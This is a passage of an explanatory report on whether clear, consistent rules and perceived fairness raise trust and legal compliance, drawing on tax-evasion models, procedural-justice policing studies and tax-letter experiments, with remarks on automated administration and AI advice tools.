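# Clear and consistent rules, public trust and compliance in automated government

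## What do legitimacy, trust and compliance mean, and why might clear rules affect them?

Compliance research studies why people do or don't obey the law. Many of the political scientists, psychologists, economists and lawyers who contribute to it share an old idea that people obey more readily, and trust institutions more, when rules are clear, consistent with one another and applied equally to everyone. This idea has become more important as governments hand some of their work to software. Automated administration means public decisions or checks that software makes or largely determines. Examples range from a fixed formula for a pension to a machine-learning system that flags suspicious tax returns. A fixed formula gives the same answer every time for the same facts, but that does not guarantee that people will trust the result or obey it.

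Much of the evidence comes from taxation, because few other laws produce comparable records of whether people complied. Tax agencies have records of what people declared, and can audit (examine) their returns to find out what they owed.

### Legitimacy, trust and two kinds of obedience

Perceived legitimacy is the belief that an authority has the right to make rules and that people ought to obey it, whether or not it deserves that belief. Philosophers often use "legitimacy" to mean that power really is justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates this normative concept from a descriptive one, which covers only what people believe. The descriptive concept comes mainly from the German sociologist Max Weber, who held that every system of authority, and every willingness to obey, rests on a belief. Weber traced the belief to tradition, faith in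 a leader's charisma, or confidence in the legality of the system. Clear and even-handed rules bear on the last of these.

The political theorist David Beetham objected that counting how many people believe an authority is legitimate leaves out the standards by which they judge it. For Beetham, power is legitimate when people's own beliefs would justify it. This definition helps predict obedience, since an authority with plenty of support today may lose it quickly once people learn that it has been breaking standards they held all along. Perceived legitimacy is also not a sign of good government. Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009) write in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs* that it implies only that the population acquiesces, and that governments have often called on it to support morally dubious laws.

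Trust is the expectation that an institution will act competently and fairly. Researchers usually measure it with surveys. People who trust an institution also tend to see it as legitimate, but a person may think the tax agency is slow and error-prone and still feel obliged to pay their taxes.

Compliance is doing what the law requires, for whatever reason. Willingness to comply is narrower and means being ready to obey without force, rather than obeying because one fears getting caught or has no chance to cheat.

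Levi and colleagues link these ideas in a causal chain. Citizens judge a government's trustworthiness by its leaders' motives, its administrative competence and its performance. They also judge its procedural justice, which is fairness in how officials reach a decision, regardless of whether the outcome is favourable. Officials show this fairness by hearing people out, staying neutral, showing respect and giving reasons. Both judgements affect citizens' sense of obligation, which in turn affects compliance. The researchers tested this using interviews with 23,151 people in 18 African countries in 2005. Respondents who saw their government as trustworthy and fair were more willing to defer to the police, the courts and the tax department. The interviews measured stated willingness, not actual behaviour such as paying tax.

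Trust does not always lead to compliance, and people can comply without trust. A shop assistant may think the tax agency is corrupt and still pay in full because the employer deducts the tax from each pay packet. Mascagni (2016) observes in *From the Lab to the Field*, a review of tax experiments, that such withholding leaves most employees no real choice about evading. A newly self-employed photographer may think the agency is honest and competent and want to pay, but still send in a wrong return because she couldn't understand the rules on deducting the cost of a home studio.

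The same gap affects measurement. People seldom answer honestly about cheating, so surveys tend to ask indirectly, for instance whether most people believe they should declare their income truthfully. In a vignette experiment, researchers randomly vary the description of a situation (the official listened, or did not) and ask respondents to judge it. This isolates a cause, but the measured effect is still an opinion, which can be a poor guide to conduct. *Enforced versus voluntary tax compliance* (Kirchler, Hoelzl and Wahl, 2008) describes a comparison of fined tax evaders with honest taxpayers, in which attitudes partly explained how much evasion people admitted to but did not predict what they had actually done. Random audits provide better evidence on compliance. Because the agency picks returns by chance, the errors it finds can represent those of the whole population.

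### What makes a rule a good one

People who ask for better rules are usually asking for several things at once. Clarity means a reader can work out what a rule requires. Coherence means the rules do not conflict. Consistency means treating similar cases the same way across people, places and time. Transparency means outsiders can see the rules and how officials or programs use them to reach decisions.

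A café owner could encounter clarity, coherence, consistency or transparency without the others. Suppose the hygiene code requires the back door to stay open and the fire code requires it to stay shut. Both rules are clear, but together they are incoherent. If the council repeals one but its inspectors fine only cafés run by recent immigrants, the rules are clear and coherent but applied inconsistently. If the council then tries to fix this by having a computer choose whom to inspect, using a secret formula that treats every café alike, treatment becomes more consistent but less transparent.

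A simple rule is not always clear. "Pay a reasonable amount" is simple, but nobody could work out from it how much to pay, while a long schedule of rates may leave no one in doubt. Simple law does not always benefit citizens either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) recalls Montesquieu's eighteenth-century argument that despots tend to have very simple laws and apply them without allowing argument, whereas legal complexity can protect people's dignity.

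The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller wrote the classic list of what rules need. In *The Morality of Law*, Fuller (1964) described an imaginary King Rex, who wanted to be a great lawgiver but failed at every attempt. Rex's laws were at different times incoherent, retroactive, self-contradictory and impossible to obey, and Fuller drew eight requirements from these failures. The definitions here follow the philosopher David Luban's short versions, which Harmon (2025) adopts in *Declaring Law*. The examples are invented.

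| Requirement | What it demands | A tax law that would fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Laws take the form of general rules | A levy on one named person |
| Publicity | Authorities publish the laws | A table of rates that only inspectors may read |
| Prospectivity | Laws do not reach back in time | A June law taxing gifts made in January |
| Clarity | People can understand the laws | A tax on "unusual" gains |
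| Coherence | Laws do not contradict one another | One section exempts tips and another taxes them |
| Feasibility | People are able to comply | A return due before the year's figures exist |
| Constancy | Laws do not change too rapidly | A deduction with a new definition every month |
| Congruence | Officials apply the laws as written | A published exemption that officials refuse to grant |

Clarity and coherence have their own rows in the table. Much modern law is technical, and clarity need not mean that every lay reader understands every statute. On one view, it is enough that a competent adviser can get a reliable picture of the law. Publicity is the core of transparency, but transparency requires more, since a published statute reveals little about how an office handled a particular file. Publicity also matters because laws address both citizens and officials, as the Stanford Encyclopedia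 of Philosophy explains. A secret law can still instruct officials, but it cannot warn the people whom they will hold to account.

Consistency does not match any single row of the table because it draws on both generality and congruence. Officials who refuse a published exemption to every applicant treat like cases alike but fail to apply the law as written. This distinction matters for software, which can repeat the same unlawful calculation in every case.

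Fuller considered the eight requirements a kind of morality. He thought that judging people by secret or retroactive rules, or ordering them to do the impossible, was an affront to their dignity as responsible agents. The English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart replied that the list described mere efficiency, and that the rules for an effective poisoning could satisfy it too. Most legal philosophers sided with Hart. Neither argument is empirical, but each suggests a testable reason why rules that meet the requirements might raise compliance. People might comply more simply because they can follow the rules, or because they see the rules as a form of respect and feel a stronger obligation in return. Citizens might resent a secret rule even if Hart is right about the morality.

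### Ability, deterrence and willingness

A rule can change what people do in three ways. It can affect whether they know what to do and can do it (ability), whether they think they owe obedience (willingness), and whether they expect to get caught (deterrence). Mascagni sorts the causes of tax compliance in nearly the same way, into practical issues, deterrence and "tax morale", an umbrella term for reasons such as conscience, reciprocity and what one's peers do.

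Clear rules could improve compliance through ability, deterrence and willingness. The photographer lacks only the ability to comply, so a plainer rule on home studios would make her compliant without changing her opinion of anyone. Clear rules also help with deterrence, because an evader can claim to have misunderstood a vague rule and the agency will struggle to prove otherwise. Finally, clear rules let people see whether officials treated them as they treat others. This ought to affect their willingness to comply if the psychologist Tom Tyler, a leading figure in research on procedural justice, is right that fair procedures make people feel more bound to obey.

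Transparency can help compliance in one way and hurt it in another. An agency that published a tiny audit rate would reassure evaders. The laboratory evidence that Kirchler and colleagues reviewed is split. In one experiment, higher audit rates reduced evasion a little, mainly when participants knew the exact percentages instead of hearing "high" or "low"; in another, vague information produced more compliance. Trust raises a similar problem. The legal scholar Engel (2026) notes in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that transparency gives citizens more information but also spreads the news of occasional mistakes.

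### The arithmetic of evasion

Economists have worked out the deterrence route in the most detail. Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published the standard model in 1972, adapting Gary Becker's economic theory of crime, and Shlomo Yitzhaki amended it in 1974. In the model, the taxpayer treats evasion as a gamble. Let y be true income, t the tax rate and e the income the taxpayer leaves off the return, so the evaded tax is te. Let p be the chance that the agency detects the evasion, and f the penalty as a share of the evaded tax.

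An honest taxpayer keeps y(1 − t). An evader whom the agency misses keeps te more than that. An evader whom the agency catches pays the tax after all, plus the penalty, and so ends up fte below the honest taxpayer. On average, then, evasion brings

(1 − p)te − pfte = te[1 − p(1 + f)].

This is positive exactly when p(1 + f) is below 1, and a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average result, will then evade.

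Take a house painter who hides 1,000 of cash earnings taxed at 30 per cent. The evaded tax is 300. Let the penalty rate f be 0.75, so that detection costs 225 on top of the tax. If the chance of detection is 2 per cent, the painter's expected result is

0.98 × 300 − 0.02 × 225 = 294 − 4.50 = 289.50,

a gain of almost the whole tax. If the chance is 90 per cent, it is

0.10 × 300 − 0.90 × 225 = 30 − 202.50 = −172.50,

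a substantial loss. The painter and the penalty are the same in both cases. The break-even point lies at a detection chance of 1/1.75, or about 57 per cent. To deter the painter at 2 per cent by penalties alone, the law would need a fine of 49 times the evaded tax.

Both probabilities are plausible. Slemrod (2018), in *Tax Compliance and Enforcement*, writes that in most countries the chance of detection is close to one for an employee's undeclared pay and generally much lower for self-employment income, though it rises with the amount hidden. The difference comes from third-party reporting, in which employers, banks and others send a taxpayer's figures directly to the tax agency. The agency learns of self-reported income, such as the painter's cash, only from the taxpayer.

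Most people dislike risk, and the full model allows for that. The taxpayer chooses e to maximise expected utility,

(1 − p)U(y(1 − t) + te) + pU(y(1 − t) − fte),

where U is the satisfaction that a given amount of money brings. Aversion to risk shrinks the amount of evasion without moving the threshold, because a small enough gamble carries hardly any risk. Suppose that the 1,000 is the painter's whole income and the chance of detection is 50 per cent. Then p(1 + f) is 0.875, and a risk-neutral painter hides everything for an expected gain of 37.50. A painter with logarithmic utility, a common way to represent moderate caution, would evade about 117 of the 300.

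Yitzhaki amended Allingham and Sandmo's model by levying the penalty on the evaded tax, as in the sums above, instead of on the undeclared income. Borck (2004), in *Income Tax Evasion and the Penalty Structure*, compared the two versions and found more evasion and less revenue under Yitzhaki's. With his penalty, a higher tax rate raises the gain from evasion and the fine in the same proportion, so its only effect is to make the taxpayer poorer. If people take fewer risks as they grow poorer, higher taxes should, oddly, reduce evasion. Most of the studies in Kirchler and colleagues' review found the opposite or mixed results.

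If taxpayers behaved purely as the model assumes, Mascagni writes, evasion would be far more common than it is, since most countries can audit only a small share of returns. Wages explain part of this gap, because they face a much higher chance of detection than the audit rate suggests. Perception may explain another part. Taxpayers act on the chance of detection they believe they face, and agencies try to influence that belief. Slemrod reports that the US Internal Revenue Service issues a disproportionate number of press releases about enforcement in the weeks before the April filing deadline, but adds that nobody has yet demonstrated that the timing sways would-be evaders. The model also leaves out any intrinsic readiness to pay. It treats a fine like any other cost and gives no weight to the illegality of evasion itself.

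### Trust and power on a slippery slope

Kirchler and colleagues set out to put that readiness to pay on the same map as fear. Their "slippery slope" framework has two dimensions. Power is the taxpayers' perception that the authorities can detect evasion and punish it. Trust is the general opinion that the tax authorities are benevolent and work for the common good. (This is a little narrower than trust in the usual survey sense, since skill at catching evaders falls under power.)

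Compliance can be pictured as the height of a surface above a floor, with power along one edge and trust along the other. Where both are low, people act in their own interest and compliance is at its minimum. As power increases, detection and fines become more likely and compliance rises, much as in the deterrence model. This compliance is enforced, whereas the compliance that comes from greater trust is voluntary. Both effects are assumed to diminish as power or trust grows. Power and trust each matter most when the other is low, and when either is at its maximum, the other makes no difference to how much people pay.

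High compliance is stable only at extremes that no real agency reaches, and everywhere else it tends to fall. Once trust has fallen, an ordinary audit looks like an accusation. The taxpayer feels entitled to hold something back, the agency responds with a more thorough audit, and the taxpayer takes this as proof of unfair treatment. People also lose trust more easily than they regain it. But power can build trust too, because honest taxpayers who see the agency catch evaders have more reason to trust it. The framework's designers cite a comparison of Chile with Argentina that attributes a rise in both trust and compliance in Chile to credible sanctions.

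Clear rules matter at several points in the framework. Kirchler and colleagues argue that people who understand the tax system tend to trust it, and that news of successful audits makes an agency look more powerful. A person fined for an honest mistake under an ambiguous law may conclude that the system is unjust and try to recover the money by evading tax. On this account, a harsh enough response to the photographer's confusion over her home studio could lead her to evade tax deliberately.

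The surface is an illustration, and its shape is assumed. Kirchler and colleagues used it to make sense of earlier findings that they called inconsistent. A later survey of 476 self-employed taxpayers, *Trust, Power, and Tax Compliance*, clearly supported the main assumptions. The self-employed are a suitable group to survey because they have real opportunities to evade tax, but questionnaires have the same weakness as all attitude data. Without waiting for firmer proof, tax authorities in several European countries now pursue cooperative arrangements with taxpayers, under labels such as "horizontal monitoring". In *Cooperative tax compliance*, Kirchler, Kogler and Muehlbacher (2014) credit the psychological approach with this change.

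### A ladder of automated administration

How software affects ability, deterrence and willingness depends on which part of an official's work it takes over. The lowest level of automation is calculation, in which a program applies a fixed formula to figures that someone has entered. This affects ability because nobody has to learn the formula or do the sums. It may also affect willingness if people value being certain that their neighbour's figures went through the same formula.

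With pre-filling, the agency completes a tax return from its own data and the taxpayer confirms or corrects it. This makes taxpayers better able to comply, and it also deters evasion because the completed boxes show how much the agency already knows. An empty box can have the opposite effect if a painter paid in cash infers from it that nobody has reported the income.

Risk scoring ranks people or firms by their predicted likelihood of error or fraud, to choose whom to check. Tax administrations already use software to aim audits at the most suspicious cases, as Engel notes. In the deterrence model, scoring raises p for those who evade most without increasing the number of audits. However, it could make people less willing to comply. If a score singles people out and no one can explain why, they may read the audit as an accusation, which starts the downward slide.

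At the next level of automation, software grants the benefit, refuses the licence or issues the fine without an official looking at the case. This could affect all three routes. Applicants may need to supply only facts, penalties can become swift and nearly certain, and similar cases can be treated alike. But procedural justice also includes a hearing and reasons, which a program may not provide. Automation at this level can also let people comply without having to follow a rule, as when a system calculates and collects a citizen's tax without asking.

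Conversational advice is the top rung only in the sense that the software's wording is the least restricted. The software answers citizens' questions about what the rules require but decides no cases. It should mainly affect people's ability to comply, and the effect could be large for those who cannot afford an accountant. However, the advice may be wrong, because language models, the systems behind it, tend to give an answer even when they are only mildly confident that it is correct. Engel thinks this is a small worry when governments use them to draft rules, because human supervisors are likely to spot the mistakes. The photographer who asks about her home studio has no supervisor to check the answer, and a confident wrong one would leave her still trusting the agency and breaking its rules.

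## Do people obey the law more when they see authorities as fair?

Much of the research on this question goes back to a telephone survey in Chicago. In the spring of 1984, interviewers working for Tom Tyler asked a random sample of 1,575 residents about the police, the courts and how often the residents themselves broke the law. A year later, the interviewers questioned 804 of the same people again. In *Why People Obey the Law*, Tyler (1990) concluded that people are more likely to comply when they see legal authorities as legitimate, and that their view of legitimacy depends on whether they think the authorities' procedures are fair.

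### The Chicago study

Tyler measured compliance by asking people how often they committed everyday offences such as speeding or littering. His measure of legitimacy combined a felt obligation to obey with general support for the institutions. General support is close to what most surveys call trust, so the Chicago findings on legitimacy are partly findings on trust. According to Nix's (2021) review of the field, *Procedural Justice in Policing*, legitimacy still predicted compliance after Tyler controlled for age, gender, race, income and education.

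Tyler also compared legitimacy with two rival explanations, the fear of being caught and the belief that an act is wrong in itself. In a later essay, *Obeying the Law in America*, Tyler recalls that legitimacy and morality both influenced everyday compliance. In *Understanding Legal Compliance*, a review of the book, Hamilton (1991) explains that Tyler concentrated on legitimacy because authorities can change it more easily than they can change people's morals.

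The second round of interviews let Tyler check whether people whose opinion of the police fell during the year also began to break more laws, whereas a single survey can only compare different people. It also let him study the effect of real encounters with the police or courts, though only 652 people in the first round and 291 in the second had recently had one in which they had something at stake. Hamilton thought this part of the study was the book's great strength but also most needed replication. It used the fewest people and the most complicated statistics, and several different causal models can fit the same data.

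### From fair treatment to obedience

Tyler's theory, like Levi and colleagues', holds that fair procedure leads to legitimacy, which leads to compliance. Suppose an officer stops a driver for speeding. The driver probably doesn't know what penalty would be fair. Nix explains that most people don't know the law well enough to judge outcomes, so they look for signs that the officer reached the decision fairly. The driver might consider whether she let him explain and whether she seemed to treat him as she would treat anyone else. Fair treatment also reassures him that he is a valued member of society. He becomes more willing to believe that the police have a right to give orders, and that belief leads him to keep to the limit even on an empty road where nobody could catch him.

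The people Tyler interviewed judged fairness by the officials' motives, honesty, ethics and lack of bias, the quality of the decision, their own chance to state their case, and whether anyone could correct a mistake. Consistency is covered mainly by lack of bias, and most of the other criteria are separate from it. Most of the experiments described below changed several of these factors at once, usually by having officers explain more and behave more politely, so their results cannot isolate the effect of consistency.

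The theory appeals to governments because it implies that people will obey without constant surveillance. Tyler, Goff and MacCoun (2015), in *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing in the United States*, argue that perceived legitimacy influences compliance at least as much as the perceived risk of punishment does. They say that the measured effects of deterrence are usually small and come more from the certainty of punishment than from its severity. They add that no police force could watch everyone who might copy a film illegally or drink under age, which are offences with a very low p in the evasion model.

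Hamilton accepted most of this but doubted it would hold everywhere. Revolutionary leaders tend to talk more about who gets what than about procedure. Hamilton suggested that fair procedures may help a government for a while, but perhaps not once people are short of food.

### The surveys pooled

Researchers have since repeated parts of the Chicago study in many countries, and meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies, estimates the typical strength of each link. Nix's main evidence on compliance across studies is a meta-analysis by the criminologists Walters and Bolger. It covers 64 studies from 1990 to early 2018, with 95 samples, 112,313 people and 196 effect sizes, all correlations. A correlation of 0 means two things are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. The square of the correlation is the share of variation they have in common.

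| Link | Pooled correlation | Variation in common |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural justice and legitimacy | 0.47 | 22% |
| Legitimacy and compliance | 0.14 | 2% |
| Procedural justice and compliance | 0.10 | 1% |

People who think the police are fair usually think they are legitimate too. Neither opinion strongly predicts whether a particular person obeys the law.

Walters and Bolger then used path analysis to separate the effect of fairness that runs through legitimacy from any direct effect. The idea is easy to see from the three pooled correlations. If fairness and legitimacy both predict compliance, their separate contributions (in standard units) are

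legitimacy: (0.14 − 0.10 × 0.47) / (1 − 0.47²) ≈ 0.12

fairness: (0.10 − 0.14 × 0.47) / (1 − 0.47²) ≈ 0.04.

The effect through legitimacy is then 0.47 × 0.12, or about 0.06, and the remaining 0.04 is direct. This simplifies their calculation, which also weighted the studies and allowed for differences between them. With all the data, they found that both effects were statistically significant. When they kept only longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time, the direct effect was no longer significant, but the links from fairness to legitimacy and from legitimacy to compliance remained.

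That fits Tyler's chain, but the longitudinal evidence is thin. Only 12 of the 95 samples were longitudinal, and only five of those had all three correlations. In one of the five, researchers measured fairness six years before compliance but legitimacy only four years before, which put fairness at a disadvantage. Results also varied between studies far more than chance would produce. One likely reason is that some studies measured compliance as past offending and others as a stated intention about an imaginary situation.

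*A systematic review and meta-analysis of procedural justice and legitimacy in policing* (Chan, Bradford and Stott, 2023) is a later and much larger meta-analysis, with 123 studies and 200,966 people, but it covers only the link between fairness and legitimacy. The pooled correlation was 0.41, or 0.35 after correcting for unfavourable studies that may have gone unpublished. The link was stronger in more developed countries. Earlier work in Ghana and South Africa had suggested that where people feel less secure, they may care more about whether the police are effective. Chan and colleagues found that part of the link ran through social identity, the feeling of belonging to the group that the police represent, but they point out that researchers usually assume this causal order and very rarely test it.

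### Do law-abiding people simply think better of the police?

The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep challenged the whole body of evidence in 2017. In *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (2020), they still saw no good evidence that when the police treat people more fairly, people come to see them as more legitimate and so obey the law more. Most of the surveys, like Levi and colleagues' African interviews, took place at one point in time, which leaves two other explanations open.

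People who see authorities as fair may obey the law more because something else causes both. A person with a steady job, a family and respectable friends has more to lose by breaking the law and probably also gets on better with the police, so her social ties would explain both her obedience and her good opinion of officers. Another possible common cause is people's broader sense of how fairly members of their society treat one another, which Nix describes as partly shaping their views of the police. Researchers can control for income or education, but they can't measure everything that might matter.

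The other explanation is that breaking the law leads people to see authorities as unfair. People who break the law may receive rougher treatment, or may come to resent the police who pursue them. Nix and colleagues tested part of this by giving officers in two police agencies written descriptions of a routine encounter in which the citizen's behavior was randomly varied. Officers who read about a disrespectful, uncooperative citizen were less likely to think it was important to treat that person fairly.

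Studies of young offenders raise the same doubt about the link between fairness and legitimacy. In earlier work, Walters found that among 18-year-old men with long records of delinquency, belief in the law's legitimacy predicted how fair they thought the authorities were a year later, but perceived fairness did not predict later belief in its legitimacy. *Reassessing the Relationship Between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy* also examines which came first among young offenders, and concludes that it is unclear whether fairer policing would make them see the police as more legitimate. These offenders may be unusual, since many had already dealt with the police often enough to have firm opinions.

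Nagin and Telep say their criticism goes beyond a call for more randomised experiments. They argue that people form their view of the police over a lifetime, from family, neighbourhood, history and culture, so one polite roadside conversation may do little to change it. They also doubt that fair treatment would reduce violence or theft, because nearly everyone already accepts that the law is right to forbid these, whatever their view of the police. This argument is weaker for tax. Whether people declare a cash payment for painting a fence may depend more on what they think of the government, so tax compliance could respond to legitimacy even if violent crime does not.

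Nagin and Telep think fair treatment by the police has value whatever its effect on crime. *The Limits of Procedural Justice* also argues that if some courteous tactics do make people more compliant, those tactics need moral and legal scrutiny. For example, an officer might use a friendly manner to get someone to agree to a search they could legally refuse.

### Experiments with fairer policing

Experiments can deal with the common-cause problem by changing how officials behave and comparing the results. Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Legitimacy in Policing*, found 30 usable studies, containing 41 separate evaluations, of programmes in which police tried to raise their legitimacy or used at least one element of procedural justice. Some evaluations were randomised, but many only compared similar areas or looked at one area before and after the programme.

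They reported results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of a favourable outcome with and without the programme. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If half of an untreated group would cooperate, a ratio of 1.62 implies that about 62 per cent of the treated group would.

| Outcome | Evaluations | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with or confidence in police | 29 | 1.75 | 1.54 to 1.99 |
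| Compliance or cooperation | 8 | 1.62 | 1.13 to 2.32 |
| Perceived procedural justice | 14 | 1.47 | 1.16 to 1.86 |
| Perceived legitimacy | 7 | 1.58 | 0.85 to 2.95 |

The average effect on legitimacy looks as large as the others, but its interval includes 1, so the programmes may have had no effect on it. Four of the seven evaluations came from a single project in Canberra, where police held conferences for offenders as an alternative to court. The conferences raised perceived legitimacy a good deal, while the two community-policing programmes and a scheme of informal contact with schoolchildren made almost no difference. The compliance figure is limited in a different way, because only one of the studies behind it observed what people did and the others asked what they intended to do.

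The best-known experiment took place in 2010 at roadside breath tests in Queensland, Australia, where police stop drivers at random to check for alcohol. Researchers randomly assigned 60 of these operations to an ordinary or a scripted approach. Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues report in *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy* that the ordinary stop lasted about 20 seconds, with little talk beyond how to blow into the device. In the scripted stop, which took about 40 seconds, officers explained that they had picked the driver at random, said how many people had died in road crashes, and invited the driver's views. In surveys afterwards, drivers who had heard the script saw the police as more legitimate and were more willing to cooperate with them, for example by reporting crimes. Based on this trial, the US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions rates the approach "Promising" in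 *Queensland Community Engagement Trial (QCET)*. The surveys could not show whether anyone drove drunk less often.

Attempts to repeat the Queensland result have been disappointing. In December 2013 Police Scotland had road officers deliver similar messages, with a leaflet, during a road safety campaign. Drivers ended up less satisfied and less trusting of the officers than drivers in the comparison areas. *There was data to prove it*, a column in the Canadian police magazine Blue Line that had earlier praised the Queensland script, called the Scottish results "bad". In a trial in the Turkish city of Adana, a scripted traffic stop improved drivers' opinions of the officers they met but did little for their view of the police in general.

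The Scottish result does not necessarily contradict Tyler's theory, because the script may have failed to make the stops feel fair. In a doctoral thesis, Posch reanalysed the Scottish data together with several online experiments in Britain and the United States, and found that police encounters did affect legitimacy through how fair people perceived them to be. But Posch also found that people's sense of their own power, not their social identity, linked fairness to legitimacy, so the psychology behind the link is still in dispute.

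People's view of an authority also depends on whether they agree with the rule it enforces. The survey experiment in *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy*, with about 500 participants, varied whether the police acted fairly and whether they punished something participants thought was morally acceptable. Fair procedure raised the legitimacy rating from 3.57 to 4.29. Punishing a morally acceptable act had a larger effect, lowering the rating from 4.50 to 3.36, and it also made participants less willing to obey the law in general. An agency that applies an unpopular tax fairly could therefore still lose legitimacy.

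### The three-city trial

The most thorough test so far ran for nine months each in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston between 2017 and 2020. Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, chose 40 high-crime residential streets in each city and randomly assigned half of them to officers trained in procedural justice. They matched 28 patrol officers in pairs and randomly chose one from each pair for the 40-hour training. The other officers had half a day's training on patrolling high-crime streets and concentrated only on reducing crime.

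The training changed how the officers behaved. Observers who did not know which officers had taken the course rode along on 129 shifts and recorded 508 interactions with the public. Trained officers listened more and were more neutral and respectful, and they treated people disrespectfully much less often. They also made over 60 per cent fewer arrests.

Residents noticed some of this. Compared with residents of the other streets, they became less likely to say that police harassed people on their street or used too much force. The result for force is fairly fragile, because the researchers tested only for a change in the expected direction, and it would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance in a test that allowed for a change in either direction. But residents' ratings of how fair and how legitimate the police were barely changed, on their own street or across the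 city.

Weisburd and colleagues conclude that their findings do not support Tyler's full model. They suggest this may be because the officers in the trial supplied only about half to three-fifths of the police time on their streets, and untrained colleagues still answered emergency calls there. The pandemic also interrupted the trial in Houston and meant that the final survey there had to be done by telephone, though the general pattern held when Houston was excluded. Still, nobody has shown that police can change residents' views of police legitimacy by treating people better for nine months, even on the streets where they meet the public most.

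### What remains when researchers measure behaviour

People seem more inclined to do what an officer asks when they feel the officer has treated them fairly. Trained observers in Cincinnati watched 2,671 encounters between police and citizens, and Nix reports that people were less likely to disobey during the encounter if officers let them have their say. Other elements of fair treatment made a less consistent difference. Since the observers could not control who met which officer, part of the link may reflect officers listening more to people who were already cooperative.

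Later behaviour is harder to change. Mazerolle and colleagues found no fall in reoffending in police records or offenders' own reports. Studies that asked people whether they had been victims of crime again showed some improvement, but small studies with unfavourable results seemed to be missing from the evidence. When the reviewers estimated what those would have added, the overall effect disappeared.

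In the three-city trial, police recorded 14 per cent fewer crimes on the streets with trained officers than on the others during the nine months. Six months after the trial, the difference was 10 per cent and no longer statistically significant. Calls from the public about crime, which do not depend on an officer deciding to write a report, were 9 per cent lower during the trial, but chance could explain that difference. Officers who make fewer arrests may also write fewer reports, although the effect on recorded crime was larger than average in Cambridge, where officers made few arrests of any kind. Even if the whole fall is real, it happened without any visible change in legitimacy, so Tyler's chain does not explain it.

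Tax agencies can test behaviour more directly. In the 1990s the Minnesota tax department sent letters to randomly chosen taxpayers. One version described the public services taxes pay for, and another told people that most taxpayers are honest. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (2001), in *Do Normative Appeals Affect Tax Compliance?*, found little or no effect from either. In the Argentine town of Junín, Castro and Scartascini (2015), in *Tax Compliance and Enforcement in the Pampas*, randomly varied the message on property-tax bills. A warning about fines and legal action raised compliance by nearly five percentage points. Messages about the street lights and sewers the tax had paid for, or about how many neighbours paid, made no difference on average.

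These letters are a weak test of procedural justice, because they appealed to reciprocity and to other people's honesty, and nobody at the agency listened to a taxpayer or explained a decision. Taxpayers probably learn more about the agency's fairness from their own audits than from a sentence on a bill. So far, though, most of the link that surveys find between perceived fairness and obedience disappears when researchers change how officials act or what they write and then measure what people do. Fair treatment could plausibly have a modest effect on obedience during the encounter itself. For later lawbreaking, the best randomised estimate is a 14 per cent fall in recorded crime, which had weakened within six months. In the tax trials, appeals to fairness and honesty had an average effect close to zero.

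## Do clearer and simpler rules raise compliance?

Appeals to honesty do not help taxpayers who are already honest but have misread the form. To find out how common such taxpayers are, the Danish tax agency, Skattestyrelsen, regularly audits a random sample of businesses with fewer than 250 employees. Its *Virksomheder laver mange* (December 2025) gives the latest results, for the income years 2019 to 2021.

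### How much non-compliance is error?

Auditors went through each business's income tax and VAT (value added tax) and placed it in one of three groups.

| Business and tax | No errors | Simple errors | Gross errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, income tax | 20% | 69% | 11% |
| Self-employed, VAT | 24% | 62% | 14% |
| Small and medium-sized companies, income tax | 43% | 48% | 9% |
| Small and medium-sized companies, VAT | 39% | 50% | 11% |

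Four in five self-employed people made mistakes in their income-tax figures, and in most cases the auditors judged the mistakes to be simple. Simple errors usually come from misunderstanding the rules or not knowing them, though the agency also counts errors caused by carelessness and poor office routines as simple. Gross errors are typically deliberate or systematic.

Auditors cannot see intentions, so they look at the size of the total correction, the number of errors and whether the same error recurs. If the business pays VAT, they consider both taxes together. This method must sometimes misjudge people. A painter who deliberately overclaims a little fuel each year could seem to have made honest mistakes, and a shopkeeper who honestly misreads one rule and so gets every invoice wrong could seem to be cheating.

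The percentages also count businesses, not money, so a few gross errors could still account for much of the missing tax. And some of the simple errors are convenient for the taxpayer. The most common problem among the self-employed, at 37 per cent, was private spending in the business accounts, such as a garden tractor for the owner's own lawn. The line between private and business costs is hard to draw, as the photographer with the home studio found, but few people can be entirely unaware that a tractor for their own lawn is a private cost.

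Even so, the Danish figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that non-compliance is a calculated gamble. Between 2017 and 2019–2021, the share of self-employed people with simple income-tax errors rose from 59 to 69 per cent, while the share with gross errors fell from 13 to 11 per cent. The later samples were smaller and the estimates less certain, but if anything they suggest that confusion grew rather than dishonesty. The agency now texts guidance to the kinds of business that most often make mistakes, and since 2023 its filing system has warned businesses about obvious errors before they submit. Both measures are based on the assumption that people will get their taxes right if someone helps them. The audited years are too early to show whether the warnings worked.

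### Simpler letters in Belgium

The largest test of that assumption took place in Belgium. De Neve, Imbert and colleagues (2020), in *How to Improve Tax Compliance?*, worked with the national tax administration on four experiments that between them covered every stage of the income-tax year. Their starting point is a small extension of the evasion model. For each euro of income, a person complies if

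t + c ≤ d + m,

where t is the tax, c is the trouble of complying, d is the expected cost of being caught and m is the discomfort of not doing one's duty. Suppose that t is 0.30, d is 0.28 and m is 0.05. If complying costs 0.05 in time and worry, the left side comes to 0.35 and the right to 0.33, and the person does not comply. If a better form cuts the trouble to 0.02, the same person does, with no change in penalties or conscience.

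The experiments were designed to change c, d and m separately. To reduce the trouble of complying, the administration shortened its letters, put the amount due and the deadline in coloured boxes, and addressed people by name. It added a deterrence message to some of these simplified letters, for example that the average penalty was €209 or that officials could seize income. Other simplified letters included a moral appeal about the services that taxes pay for or the number of Belgians who pay on time. The administration assigned people to letters by the last digits of their national identity number or the day of the month they were born, which have nothing to do with how honest or organised they are.

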